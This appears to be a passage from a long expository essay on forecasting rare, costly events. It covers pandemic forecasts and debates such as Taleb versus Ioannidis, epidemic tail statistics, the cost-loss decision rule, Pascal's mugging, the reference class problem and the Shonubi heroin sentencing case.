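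R depends on how people behave as well as on the virus. Suppose everyone isolates perfectly the moment they feel ill, so that only infections before that moment still happen. If those are 10% of the total, an R of 2.6 drops to 0.26 and the outbreak soon dies. If they are 45%, R drops only to 1.17 and the outbreak keeps growing. (The two percentages are illustrations.)

This largely explains why SARS was a misleading precedent. SARS patients were most infectious when they were seriously ill, often in hospital, where staff could isolate them. *A Novel Coronavirus Emerging in China*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 2020, stressed how much both SARS and MERS had spread inside hospitals. In South Korea, one traveller with MERS had caused an outbreak of 186 cases. Such outbreaks are frightening, but better hospital hygiene can end them.

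David Manheim, a superforecaster, used COVID-19 to show how hard it is to choose a reference class. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), he argued that by mid-March the emerging diseases of the past decade were clearly the wrong class. He thought the best class was diseases that keep spreading unless control measures stop them. For the American response, he suggested looking at the failures of the country's institutions rather than at a preparedness index built on earlier data. But he thought these choices were obvious only in retrospect. Choosing the class requires a model of how epidemics work, so the outside view depends on an inside view.

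Manheim is too pessimistic about how much forecasters could have known. In January, Imperial's whole range for R was above 1. That was not enough by itself, because SARS and Ebola also had an R above 1 before people brought them under control. The outcome depended on whether control would work this time, which nobody knew in January. By the end of February, Italy, Iran and South Korea had found large outbreaks that had been growing unnoticed. A forecaster could have chosen Manheim's class at that point without hindsight.

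In January a forecaster could still have given that class some weight. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the virus was too hard to control, and that a pandemic was 80% likely if it was and 2% likely if it wasn't. The forecast is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 25%. These inputs are invented, but to defend a forecast of 3%, a forecaster would have had to be almost certain that control would work.

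Knowing about exponential growth did not make people good at forecasting it. Manheim describes forecasters who began with a straight line, replaced it with an exponential curve, and then moved on to a standard epidemic model. They ran the model a hundred times with slightly different values of R and got a narrow range of outcomes. Then schools reopened or people grew cautious, and the actual outcome fell outside that range. The epidemic model's forecasts were a little better on average, but its range was a much worse guide to how wrong they might be.

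### Alarms that came to little

In February 1976 a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, it had infected perhaps 200 other soldiers, and few young people were immune. These facts made a pandemic the following winter plausible. The United States began a national vaccination campaign in October and reached more than 40 million people. The virus never appeared outside the base. The government stopped the campaign in December because the vaccine seemed to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it.

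Before anyone took precautions, each person with SARS infected between two and three others on average, so unchecked growth would have produced millions of cases within months. Instead there were about 8,000, and the outbreak was over by July 2003.

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. The fear was that a mutation would let it pass easily between people, and in 2005 a senior United Nations official warned that a flu pandemic could kill up to 150 million. Twenty years later there had been roughly 1,000 known human cases. The virus had spread to American dairy cows and infected dozens of farm workers, but by early 2025 it still had not begun to spread steadily from person to person.

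In 2009 another swine flu did become a pandemic, so reasoning from the mechanism correctly predicted its spread but not the number of deaths. Modellers projected 3,100 to 65,000 deaths in Britain, and 457 people died. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) lists this among many failures of epidemic forecasting, along with a forecast that mad cow disease would kill between 50 and 150,000 people in Britain. The actual number was near the bottom of that range.

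During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected there could be a million cases within months if nobody did more to stop the spread. There were about 30,000, nearly all in three West African countries. Alexander doesn't count this as a failed prediction, partly because the alarm may have helped contain the disease.

That defence is reasonable for Ebola and SARS, since isolating patients and tracing their contacts clearly reduced infections. It doesn't work for 1976, when the virus had disappeared months before the first vaccination, or for H5N1, which has rarely passed between people even in places with poor health care. If an alarm gets credit whether or not the disaster happens, there is no way to check whether it was right. These two cases can be checked because prevention doesn't explain why the disaster didn't happen.

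Of these five flu, coronavirus and Ebola alarms before COVID-19, only the 2009 one was followed by a pandemic, and that pandemic was much milder than people feared. The list is too short and too dependent on memory to provide a base rate, but it shows that plausible mechanisms for a pandemic are common. Evidence that such a mechanism is already working, such as steady spread in several countries at once, is much rarer.

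Some of these forecasts may look worse than they were. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives an example of a skewed distribution in which 85% of outcomes fall below the average and half fall below 13% of it. Someone who correctly forecast the average every time would seem to be raising a false alarm 85% of the time. Uncertainty about growth rates causes the same problem. Suppose cases will grow at a continuous rate of either 10% or 20% a day for 30 days, with equal probability. They multiply by 20 in the first scenario and by 403 in the second, for an average of 212. Growth at the average rate of 15% would multiply them by only 90.

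### Seventy-two epidemics

The longer record is much worse than the recent one. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, starting with the plague of Athens in 429 BC. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Four epidemics (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 flu and HIV) caused about 80% of the deaths.

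The tolls above 200,000 fit a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.62, lower than any of those for films or startups. When the exponent is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, and the average of the record keeps jumping as new disasters join it. A true average must exist, though, because no epidemic can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by stretching the scale. If y is the death toll, L the smallest toll they counted and H the world's population, they replaced y with:

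z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

For any toll on record, z is almost the same as y, but as y approaches the whole population, z grows without limit. Fitting the Pareto distribution to z and converting the result back into deaths gives an average of 20.1 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the record. For all epidemics in the class, the average is 7 million instead of 4.9 million. On this estimate, the historical average is about 30% too low because the record doesn't include the worst epidemics that could happen.

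The exponent is uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb estimated its inverse as 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, so the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, the value below which the distribution has a finite average. Their result held up when they changed every death toll at random by up to 20% and when they left out up to seven epidemics. Those checks cover errors in the data but not a wrong choice of curve.

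Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a log-normal curve, which is also very skewed but always has a finite average, fitted the 72 epidemics just as well. The Pareto distribution was an equally good description only for the 21 largest, and its exponent kept rising as Corral raised the cut-off, as it would if the data were log-normal. The record can't establish an infinite average, as Corral says, but his own fitted values imply an average of around 11 million deaths, even after excluding epidemics larger than today's population. That is more than twice the average in the record, so the practical warning holds whichever curve is correct.

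### Ioannidis against Taleb

In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* introduced a debate between the two men, who had agreed to publish their opening statements at the same time. Both sides then wrote papers for the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Antiochou and Psillos (2022), two philosophers of science, discuss the exchange as a scientific disagreement that the public should not confuse with misinformation.

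Ioannidis and colleagues complained of "astounding selection bias" in the list of 72 epidemics. They thought thousands of outbreaks might have killed more than 1,000 people and that most had left no record. The list has no epidemic originating in sub-Saharan Africa before 1920. Taleb and his co-authors replied that extreme value theory, the branch of statistics they were using, is designed for studying extremes, and that random samples of 30 epidemics from the list gave similar exponents.

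The objection barely affects the estimate of the tail, because adding small outbreaks to the list would hardly change how the largest ones compare with one another. But it matters a great deal to someone who has just heard of a new outbreak and wants to know how likely it is to become very deadly. About 25 of the 72 epidemics (35%) killed more than 200,000 people. If the full list had 2,500 entries and only those 25 were that deadly, the share would be 1%. Resampling the 72 can't detect this problem, because the missing outbreaks are absent from every sample.

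Taleb's side had the better argument about how to compare risks. Ioannidis had calculated that for people under 65 in most of the hardest-hit places, the daily risk of dying from COVID-19 was like that of driving between 13 and 101 miles. But one driver's crash doesn't cause a hundred others, whereas a contagious disease spreads, so it can become a large danger to the country by next month even if the risk to each person this week is small.

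Ioannidis and his colleagues were largely right about forecasting models. New York expected to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of reopening, but there were 896. A later review, *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, found that about two-thirds of the models forecast cases less accurately than simply assuming nothing would change.

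Assuming no change is useless for predicting a surge, but the models also did worst during surges. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined 9.7 million forecasts. During the growth phases of three large waves, ranges that should have contained the actual case count 95% of the time did so less than half the time. This supports the statistician Andrew Gelman's view of the debate. In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), he agreed with Taleb that single-number forecasts were nearly useless, and added that forecasting a whole distribution is very hard.

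Ioannidis and his colleagues were badly wrong about how serious the pandemic would be. Their June statement contrasted about 410,000 deaths by then with more than 50 million in 1918, and suggested that the virus might resemble OC43, a coronavirus that now mostly causes colds. They allowed that millions might die in a later wave. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. That is about 0.19% of the world's population, more than twice the toll of the worst of the six flu pandemics in the earlier count. Their journal paper also cast doubt on a forecast that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September, which turned out to be correct.

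The last dispute was about how new data should change a forecast. Taleb and his co-authors accused Ioannidis of wanting to wait for evidence before acting. He denied this and said he had supported early lockdowns while a death toll of 50 million was still possible, but he argued that forecasts should narrow as facts come in. Taleb and his colleagues answered that the tail stays the same however much one learns about a disease. That is true for the next unknown virus, but not for one that doctors have studied for months. By the summer of 2020 it was clear that COVID-19 killed far fewer than half of those infected, and ignoring this in a forecast would have been as careless as the 3% in March.

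### The risk in a given year

Cirillo and Taleb estimated the size of epidemics but not their frequency. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated both from four centuries of outbreaks, excluding those fought with effective medicine. They measured intensity as deaths divided by world population and by the length of the epidemic, and allowed the rate of new epidemics to vary over time.

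Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* puts the chance of a pandemic with an impact like COVID-19's at about 2% a year. A pandemic as intense as the 1918 flu should happen about once in 400 years at today's rate. The table compares these figures with the older ones.

| Event | Chance per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic killing 0.03% to 0.08% of the world | about 2% | Six since the 1700s |
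| Influenza on the scale of 1918 | 0.5% to 1.0% | Model for the insurance industry |
| Pandemic with an impact like COVID-19's | about 2% | Marani and colleagues |
| Pandemic as intense as the 1918 flu | about 0.25% | Marani and colleagues |

The estimates for a repeat of 1918 differ by a factor of two to four, which is not surprising for an event that has happened once. An earlier conference version of the same research found that the yearly chance had ranged from 0.27% to 1.75% since 1600. The rate could rise again because environmental change is bringing people into contact with more animal diseases. Marani and colleagues think this could raise the yearly chance of extreme epidemics up to threefold in the coming decades.

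If the annual rate is still 2%, there is an 18% chance of at least one pandemic like COVID-19 in the next ten years. If the rate tripled to 6%, the chance would be 46%. *Global health 2050*, a report on reducing early deaths, instead uses simulations of tens of thousands of ways that a respiratory disease could cross from animals to people and spread. The simulations can produce pandemics worse than any in the record, but how often they do depends on the assumed rates of crossing and spread. History provides very little evidence for checking those assumptions in the worst cases.

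## What to do about an event that is unlikely but costly

If the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 is 2% a year, a prediction that there won't be one next year will probably be right. A health minister who cancels an order for masks because of that prediction may still be making a mistake, since the decision also depends on what the masks cost and how much harm they would prevent. The doctor who correctly put the risk of a brain bleed at 9% and ordered no scan made the same error.

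### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't will pay L with probability p, or pL on average. The precaution is cheaper on average when C is less than pL, so the rule is:

take the precaution if p > C/L

Weather forecasters have long used this rule to work out what their forecasts are worth. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, answering the boy costs $60, while a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms could be false. Villagers who stop listening after two false alarms are demanding too much accuracy.

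If an event has a probability of 0.1% and would cause a loss 10,000 times the cost of the precaution, the threshold is 0.01%, and the probability is ten times that. Someone who always takes the precaution will waste it 999 times out of 1,000, but will still lose far less on average than someone who never takes it.

This sum needs no separate allowance for false alarms, because p already includes them. They matter more when a warning system might let people skip the precaution. Suppose an alarm sounds on 500 of 10,000 occasions, including eight of the ten occasions when the event happens. The other 492 alarms are false. In the last column of the table, the precaution is assumed to work only half the time.

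| Policy over 10,000 occasions | Total cost | Total cost if the precaution works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never take it | 100,000C | 100,000C |
| Take it only after an alarm | 20,500C | 60,500C |
| Always take it | 10,000C | 60,000C |

An alarm that is wrong 98% of the time is well worth acting on. But it is even better to take the precaution when the alarm is silent too, because two of the ten events happen in the 9,500 silent occasions. The probability of an event on a silent occasion is therefore 0.021%, about twice the threshold for taking the precaution. The alarm would have to catch more than nine of the ten events before people could skip the precaution when it was silent.

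If the precaution works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2C/L, or 0.02%, and the event's probability is still well above it. Always taking the precaution then barely beats waiting for the alarm. In general, if the precaution works a share e of the time, the threshold is C/(eL). Here the precaution would be worth taking even if it worked only slightly more than one time in ten.

People stop responding to warnings after false alarms, and Roulston and Smith adjust the rule for this. In their simplest model, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning rises to about 58% when the precaution is cheap, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. But raising the threshold helps little with rare events. It cuts average costs by less than 5% when confident forecasts are scarce and the public is very intolerant of false alarms.

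The rule also explains why the volcanologist who watched the lava earned so little credit under the Brier score. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, point out that someone who knows only the base rate must either always take a precaution or never take it. They measure a forecast by how much it saves compared with acting on the base rate alone, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. Averaged over users with every ratio of C to L from 0 to 1, this equals the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over quoting the base rate. The lava watcher's skill score is about 10%. But for an islander whose precaution costs 1% of the loss it prevents, the same forecasts capture 91% of the possible saving. Few of the users in the average have ratios that low, so the score hardly reflects what the warning is worth to people like the islander.

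### Wrong odds or wrong decisions in early 2020

Scott Alexander's essay *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* accused the press and health officials of ignoring this rule. Alexander thought the scale of COVID-19 was very hard to predict in mid-February 2020, but he complained that people heard "probably not" and treated it as "no". He argued that if the experts had put the chance of a devastating pandemic at 10%, that should have been the headline, and that a 10% or 20% chance was enough to justify quarantines and social distancing.

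He compared this with a survey he had run on a forum about probabilistic reasoning, where many people had paid to have their brains frozen after death. Frequent users gave the procedure a 12% chance of working, while a control group with no interest in it said 15%. The groups differed in what they thought a small chance was worth. Similarly, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrongly predicted on 6 February that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic, but she said it still might and rightly urged people to stock up on food and supplies.

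British records are a good test of the argument because they show what officials knew. On 28 January, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, emailed an adviser to the prime minister describing two outcomes worth planning for, without giving a probability for either (Whitty, 2020, *Contingency plans for virus*). China might bring the outbreak under control, or the virus might spread worldwide within weeks, with each case infecting two or three others and perhaps 2% of patients dying. He noted that overreacting could be expensive, since by one estimate SARS had cost the world economy $40 billion while killing fewer than 1,000 people, but he thought underreacting would be worse.

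According to Whitty's evidence, reported in *'UK was woefully unprepared'* (Denison, 2023), scientists warned Boris Johnson in early February that 100,000 to 300,000 people could die. Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in a statement on its *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that all four UK governments knew up to 80% of the population could be infected in the worst case they were planning for. But she called February "a lost month", and the governments had not planned for the possibility of a lockdown.

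The record supports Alexander on planning. Suppose a plan costs £10 million and would prevent £10 billion of harm if the worst happened (both numbers are invented). The plan is worth its cost if the chance of the worst happening is above 0.1%, and even the superforecasters' 3% was 30 times that. According to Whitty's witness statement, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), only one of the five international health emergencies declared between 2005 and the arrival of COVID-19 was a potentially significant threat to the UK. At that base rate, the next emergency would probably not threaten the UK much, but a one-in-five chance is still a good reason to make a plan.

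His argument is weaker for measures that do substantial harm themselves. If strict distancing does a fifth as much harm as it would prevent, it is justified only when the chance of the event is above 20%, and a government that believed the 3% would be right to wait. The accuracy of the forecast mattered for those decisions, and it was poor. An anonymous blog post, *A failure of prediction?*, objects that forecasts below 5% were needlessly bad, and says its author's first rough guess gave the virus only a 20% chance of dying out as SARS had. A guess recalled later is weak evidence, but the superforecasters' failure to move from 3% in March also supports the objection. Dominic Cummings, who was Johnson's adviser in early 2020, has also said that experts "were completely wrong" on most of the big questions in that period, according to BBC News, though he was responding to an inquiry that had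 just criticised him.

Alexander asks what probability officials and journalists had in mind, but he doesn't show that they privately believed 10%. Whitty's email suggests that they may not have had a number at all. Having no number is a different failure from ignoring good odds, because nobody can compare p with C/L until someone has stated p.

Hallett said a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. This is the Inquiry's best-known figure, but Johnston (2026) reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that critics say it presents speculative modelling as fact. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't settle how to respond to an unlikely disaster, because by mid-March a disaster was no longer unlikely.

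Governments can lower the cost of overreacting by choosing measures that are easy to stop. Whitty told the Inquiry that Britain was right to respond quickly to swine flu in 2009, but arguably should have wound down parts of the response sooner once it was clear that few people were dying. If a government can stop a measure after a month, the C in the rule is the cost of running it for that month.

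### Taleb and Tetlock on yes-or-no forecasts

The rule treats L as a single number, but an epidemic that passes a million deaths may stop there or go on to kill fifty million. Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that good yes-or-no forecasts are therefore a poor guide to action when losses are heavy-tailed. People tend to estimate the expected loss by multiplying the probability of passing a threshold K by a loss of K. But under a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the average loss among cases that pass K is a/(a − 1) times K. With an exponent of 1.5, that is three times K. With 1.16, which corresponds to 20% of people owning 80% of the land, it is more than seven times K. Under a normal distribution, the average is only about 14% above K at a threshold that one case in 100 passes. If a government uses K as L when losses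 follow one of these Pareto distributions, it will require a probability three or seven times too high before it acts.

An event can become less likely while the expected loss from it rises. Suppose losses follow a log-normal distribution, and its spread parameter doubles from 1 to 2 while the average loss stays the same. The chance of an above-average loss falls from 31% to 16%, but the share of the expected total that comes from such losses rises from 69% to 84%. Taleb gives the example of a trader who thinks the market will probably go up but bets that it will fall, because any fall could be much larger than the likely rise.

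Taleb accepts that some outcomes really are yes or no, such as who wins an election or whether a patient survives, but he objects to forecasting wars and epidemics the same way. In a 2020 paper with two colleagues, he called the use of forecasting tournaments for such risks a "masquerade".

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments never had that purpose. American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and his colleagues see training and precaution as complementary. Training helps forecasters tell real threats from false ones, while a precautionary policy sets how many false alarms to accept. They roughly estimate that superforecasters who catch half of all real events raise false alarms in 16% of the other cases,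 compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99% of events, even superforecasters would have to accept false alarms in 90% of the other cases.

If that skill carried over to an event with a base rate of 0.1%, a superforecaster's alarm would raise the probability to about 0.3%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to about 0.06%. The precaution with a threshold of 0.01% would be worth taking either way, while one with a threshold of 0.2% would be worth taking only after an alarm. But Tetlock and his colleagues admit that nobody has tested whether the skill carries over, and they expect the benefit of their methods to shrink toward zero as events become rarer. They also agree that estimating the worst losses calls for whole probability distributions and different scoring methods.

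Taleb and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that some risk claims are "frivolous", and they limited their call for precaution to threats that multiply and endanger a whole system. Tetlock and his colleagues argue that this concession matters a great deal, because nobody can tell a frivolous claim from a serious one without judging how probable it is. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reject the idea that forecasting and precaution are complementary and ask for proof that better probabilities help anyone. They doubt that raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. Tetlock's side asks what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had gone from 1% to 10%.

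Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Revising the probability therefore changes the decision only if some available precaution has a threshold between the old and new probabilities. Few precautions have thresholds between 15% and 17%, but many have thresholds between 1% and 10%.

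The 2023 reply also contains a formula that helps Tetlock's case. It splits the expected loss from events above a threshold K into K times the probability of passing K, plus the sum of the probabilities of passing every higher level. Good yes-or-no forecasts at enough levels would therefore give the expected loss. But forecasts at the highest levels are hard to test. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an epidemic that kills over a million people, and the tail has an exponent of 1.5. The chance of more than 100 million deaths is then 1 in 100,000, yet such epidemics account for a tenth of the expected deaths. No forecaster will ever have a track record on events that rare, so Taleb is right that the estimate has to come from a model of the tail, though whoever uses the model is still relying on a probability.

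### Pascal's mugging

If the average loss were infinite, C/L would be zero and any chance of the event would justify any precaution. The size of the world's population limits the loss from an epidemic, but the same problem arises with any story whose possible loss has no obvious limit.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a huge reward. Pascal puts the chance that he will at 1 in a quadrillion, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Tetlock and his colleagues raise a practical form of the problem by asking how improbable a worst-case story has to be before even Taleb's side would dismiss it. They warn that without such a threshold, anyone with a frightening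 enough story could veto any technology.

One answer is to put a limit on L, the size of the loss. If the worst possible loss is the death of all 8 billion people alive, a precaution that costs as much as one life is justified only if the probability of that loss is above 1 in 8 billion. People who also count future generations will get a far lower threshold, so the limit helps them much less.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested instead that p should fall as the promise grows, since very few people can ever decide the fate of vast numbers of others. If p falls as fast as L rises, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. The rule also concerns only the loss a precaution would prevent. Handing over the wallet might conceivably cause a disaster instead, and at 1 in a quadrillion Pascal has no evidence about which is more likely. With a real precaution against a 0.1% risk, such as a vaccine,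 there is usually some evidence.

Other people would ignore probabilities below a cut-off. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. A high cut-off leads to bad decisions about repeated risks. If a car journey has a 1 in 5 million chance of a fatal crash (an invented figure), a driver following Buffon's rule wouldn't bother with a seat belt on any of 50,000 journeys, although the total risk is about 1%. Some philosophers conclude that every way of avoiding the mugger has consequences at least as strange as paying him.

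Risks of 1% or 0.1% still deserve attention. People routinely insure against risks of that size, and most published estimates of catastrophe from AI are at least that high. Much smaller estimates can also be sound when they are based on tested components. Aviation regulators aim to keep catastrophic system failures below about one in a billion flight hours, and engineers can use the measured failure rates of components to check whether a system meets that target.

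When a probability below about 1 in 1,000 rests on an argument alone, the chance that the argument is flawed starts to matter more than the probability it gives. At one in a million, if the possible loss is enormous, any estimate of the expected loss depends almost entirely on a guess about how likely the event is if the argument is wrong.

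## Choosing between reference classes

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and people often get one by counting past cases. The result depends on which cases they count. The logician John Venn, whose book *The Logic of Chance* first appeared in 1866, gave a deliberately fanciful example. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, and his doctor has to decide whether to send him there. Both figures can be correct, but they support opposite decisions, and there may be no records of English people with tuberculosis.

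The philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed this difficulty in 1949 under its present name, the problem of the reference class. He held that a probability is the long-run frequency of an event in a class, so John Smith has no probability of recovering until someone assigns him to a class. Many philosophers therefore thought the problem was a weakness specific to the frequency theory.

Alan Hájek's 2007 paper *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* argued that theories of probability other than frequentism also face versions of the problem. The classical theory gives every possibility an equal share, but the shares depend on how one lists the possibilities. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, the chance that the next cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2 if one spreads the probability evenly over lengths, and 1/8 if evenly over volumes. On the propensity theory,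 a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, which depends on how one describes the set-up. Some subjectivists avoid the problem by allowing any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another, but Hájek objected that this leaves it unclear why anyone should use such probabilities as a guide. Subjectivists who want beliefs to match known frequencies still have to choose which frequencies to match.

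Hájek proposed treating every probability as conditional. The chance that John Smith benefits given that he is English and the chance given that he has tuberculosis are then different quantities that don't contradict each other. But he conceded that someone who has to act still needs to know which to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies the argument to medicine. A doctor may call a 90% probability a degree of belief rather than a fact about the patient, but must still decide which evidence should determine that belief.

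### Reichenbach, Salmon and Kyburg

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. A life insurer assessing a 50-year-old woman who smokes should use the death rate for women smokers of about that age, if it has enough of them on record, rather than the rate for all adults. The insurer can't keep narrowing the class until everyone in it is exactly like her, because the class would then contain only her.

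The rule fails when a case belongs to two classes and neither contains the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 10 paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

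The numbers in this version prove that Alfred paid, which none of the three base rates would suggest. If he hadn't, the nine scouts and two Canadians who paid would be eleven different people, but only ten people paid. The puzzle would work as intended if 12 people had paid. Reichenbach's rule also doesn't specify how many cases make statistics reliable, and three Canadians are surely too few.

Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, recommended the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous if dividing it by anything other than the outcome itself leaves the probability of the event unchanged. The insurer should separate smokers from non-smokers, because their death rates differ, but should not separate out people born on a Tuesday, because that would only leave fewer cases to count.

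Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify with a finite amount of data that a class is homogeneous, because the requirement covers every possible way of dividing it. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each person define more than a million groups, most of which will be empty. Salmon's rule also gives useless answers if the world is deterministic. A full description of how a coin leaves the hand would then separate the tosses that must land heads from those that must land tails, and every homogeneous class would have a probability of 0 or 1.

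Henry Kyburg's rules use ranges instead of single numbers. Two ranges conflict if neither lies inside the other. When they conflict and one class is part of the other, Kyburg used the narrower class. When they don't conflict, he used the more precise range. He also preferred statistics that combine a base rate with evidence, as Bayes' rule does, over the base rate alone. In the version he published with Choh Man Teng in 2001, any ranges that still conflict are replaced with one wide enough to cover them.

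Suppose 4% to 5% of a town's drivers make an insurance claim each year, and the few taxi drivers on record give a range of 3.9% to 22%. The ranges don't conflict, so the forecast for a taxi driver is the town's 4% to 5%. But one more claim could change the taxi drivers' range to 4.1% to 22%. The two ranges would then conflict, and the forecast would jump to the taxi drivers' range. For a case like Alfred's, with two overlapping classes whose ranges are far apart, the rules may give a range too wide to help.

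### How much heroin Charles Shonubi carried

In December 1991 customs officers at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York arrested Charles Shonubi, who had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. He earned $12,000 a year as a toll collector, and his passport and work records showed that he had made eight trips to Nigeria in fifteen months. The courts accepted that he had smuggled heroin on all eight. Federal sentencing rules based his punishment on the total weight, but there was no measurement of the heroin he carried on the first seven trips.

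The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months in prison. An appeals court rejected this estimate and sent the case back. The government's statistician then collected records of 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers caught at the airport in the same period, who had carried an average of 432.1 grams (*United States v. Shonubi*, Weinstein, 1995). A computer picked seven of the loads at random, added them up and repeated this 100,000 times. In 75% of the runs, the seven loads totaled more than 2,712.6 grams.

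The defence answered that couriers probably carry more as they gain practice, and that heavier loads are easier to catch. A member of the expert panel Weinstein had appointed poured a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, considered what it would be like to swallow them, and agreed that it would take practice. The panel assumed that Shonubi's first load was as small as the lightest of the 117 and that later ones grew towards 427.4 grams. The table shows how much the total depended on such choices.

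| How to estimate the earlier loads | Total for eight trips |
|---|---|
| Same as his last load | 3,419 g |
| Average of the 117 other couriers | 3,452 g |
| Growing by equal steps from the lightest load | 1,930 g |
| Growing more slowly | 1,479 g |
| Weinstein's own low estimates, reduced for doubt about each trip | 2,110 g |
| Count only what officers found | 427 g |

Weinstein settled on 1,000 to 3,000 grams. He imposed 151 months again, because the appeals court had also ordered him to add a penalty for lying under oath. When the case returned to the appeals court, Newman (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, threw out the estimate for good because the law there required "specific evidence" of what Shonubi had done, and the records covered 117 other people. The minimum sentence fell to 97 months. In a final ruling in *United States v. Shonubi*, the trial court carried out the order and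 welcomed the shorter sentence, but described the appeals court's reasoning as "of dubious validity".

Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson argued in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001) that the statistics in the case left out an important uncertainty about which reference class to use. Shonubi was a Nigerian heroin swallower at one airport, but he was also a smuggler and a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and those classes would have given other figures. The government's expert put the chance that Shonubi had imported more than 2,090.2 grams at 99%. That figure reflected how much random draws from the 117 records varied, and it was right only if those were the right records to draw from.

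There were good reasons to doubt that. The records covered only couriers whom officers had caught, whereas nobody caught Shonubi on his first seven trips. If heavy loads are easier to detect, the records overstate what he carried. The simulation also treated his seven trips as if seven different couriers had made them. If half the variation in loads comes from differences between couriers and half from differences between one courier's trips, the range of plausible totals is about 50% wider than in the simulation, even after using his last load to estimate what he typically carried.

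Weinstein had a fair reply to the demand for specific evidence. The 427.4 grams was itself an estimate, since a chemist had weighed the heroin in four of the 103 balloons and multiplied. Newman answered that those balloons were at least Shonubi's own. The defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, gave the better answer that the chemist had picked the four balloons at random. Random selection makes the sample unlikely to differ systematically from the rest, but nobody had picked the 117 couriers, or the eighth trip, at random.

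The table also shows that the choice of class mattered less than one might expect from the argument over it. Every method that estimated the earlier loads gave more than 1,000 grams, enough for the sentencing band Weinstein chose. The sentence depended mainly on whether the court would allow any estimate at all.

### Model selection, feature selection and partial pooling

Edward Cheng, a law professor, argued in 2009 that choosing a reference class is a case of what statisticians call model selection. A model that divides people into many classes will always fit past data at least as well as one that uses fewer, but some of the improvement is chance. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as the Akaike information criterion:

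AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of rates the model estimates, and L is the probability it gives to the past data when fitted as closely as possible. The better model is the one with the lower AIC. Cheng thought this practical for courts because a judge only has to find the better of the classes that the two sides propose, not the best of all possible classes.

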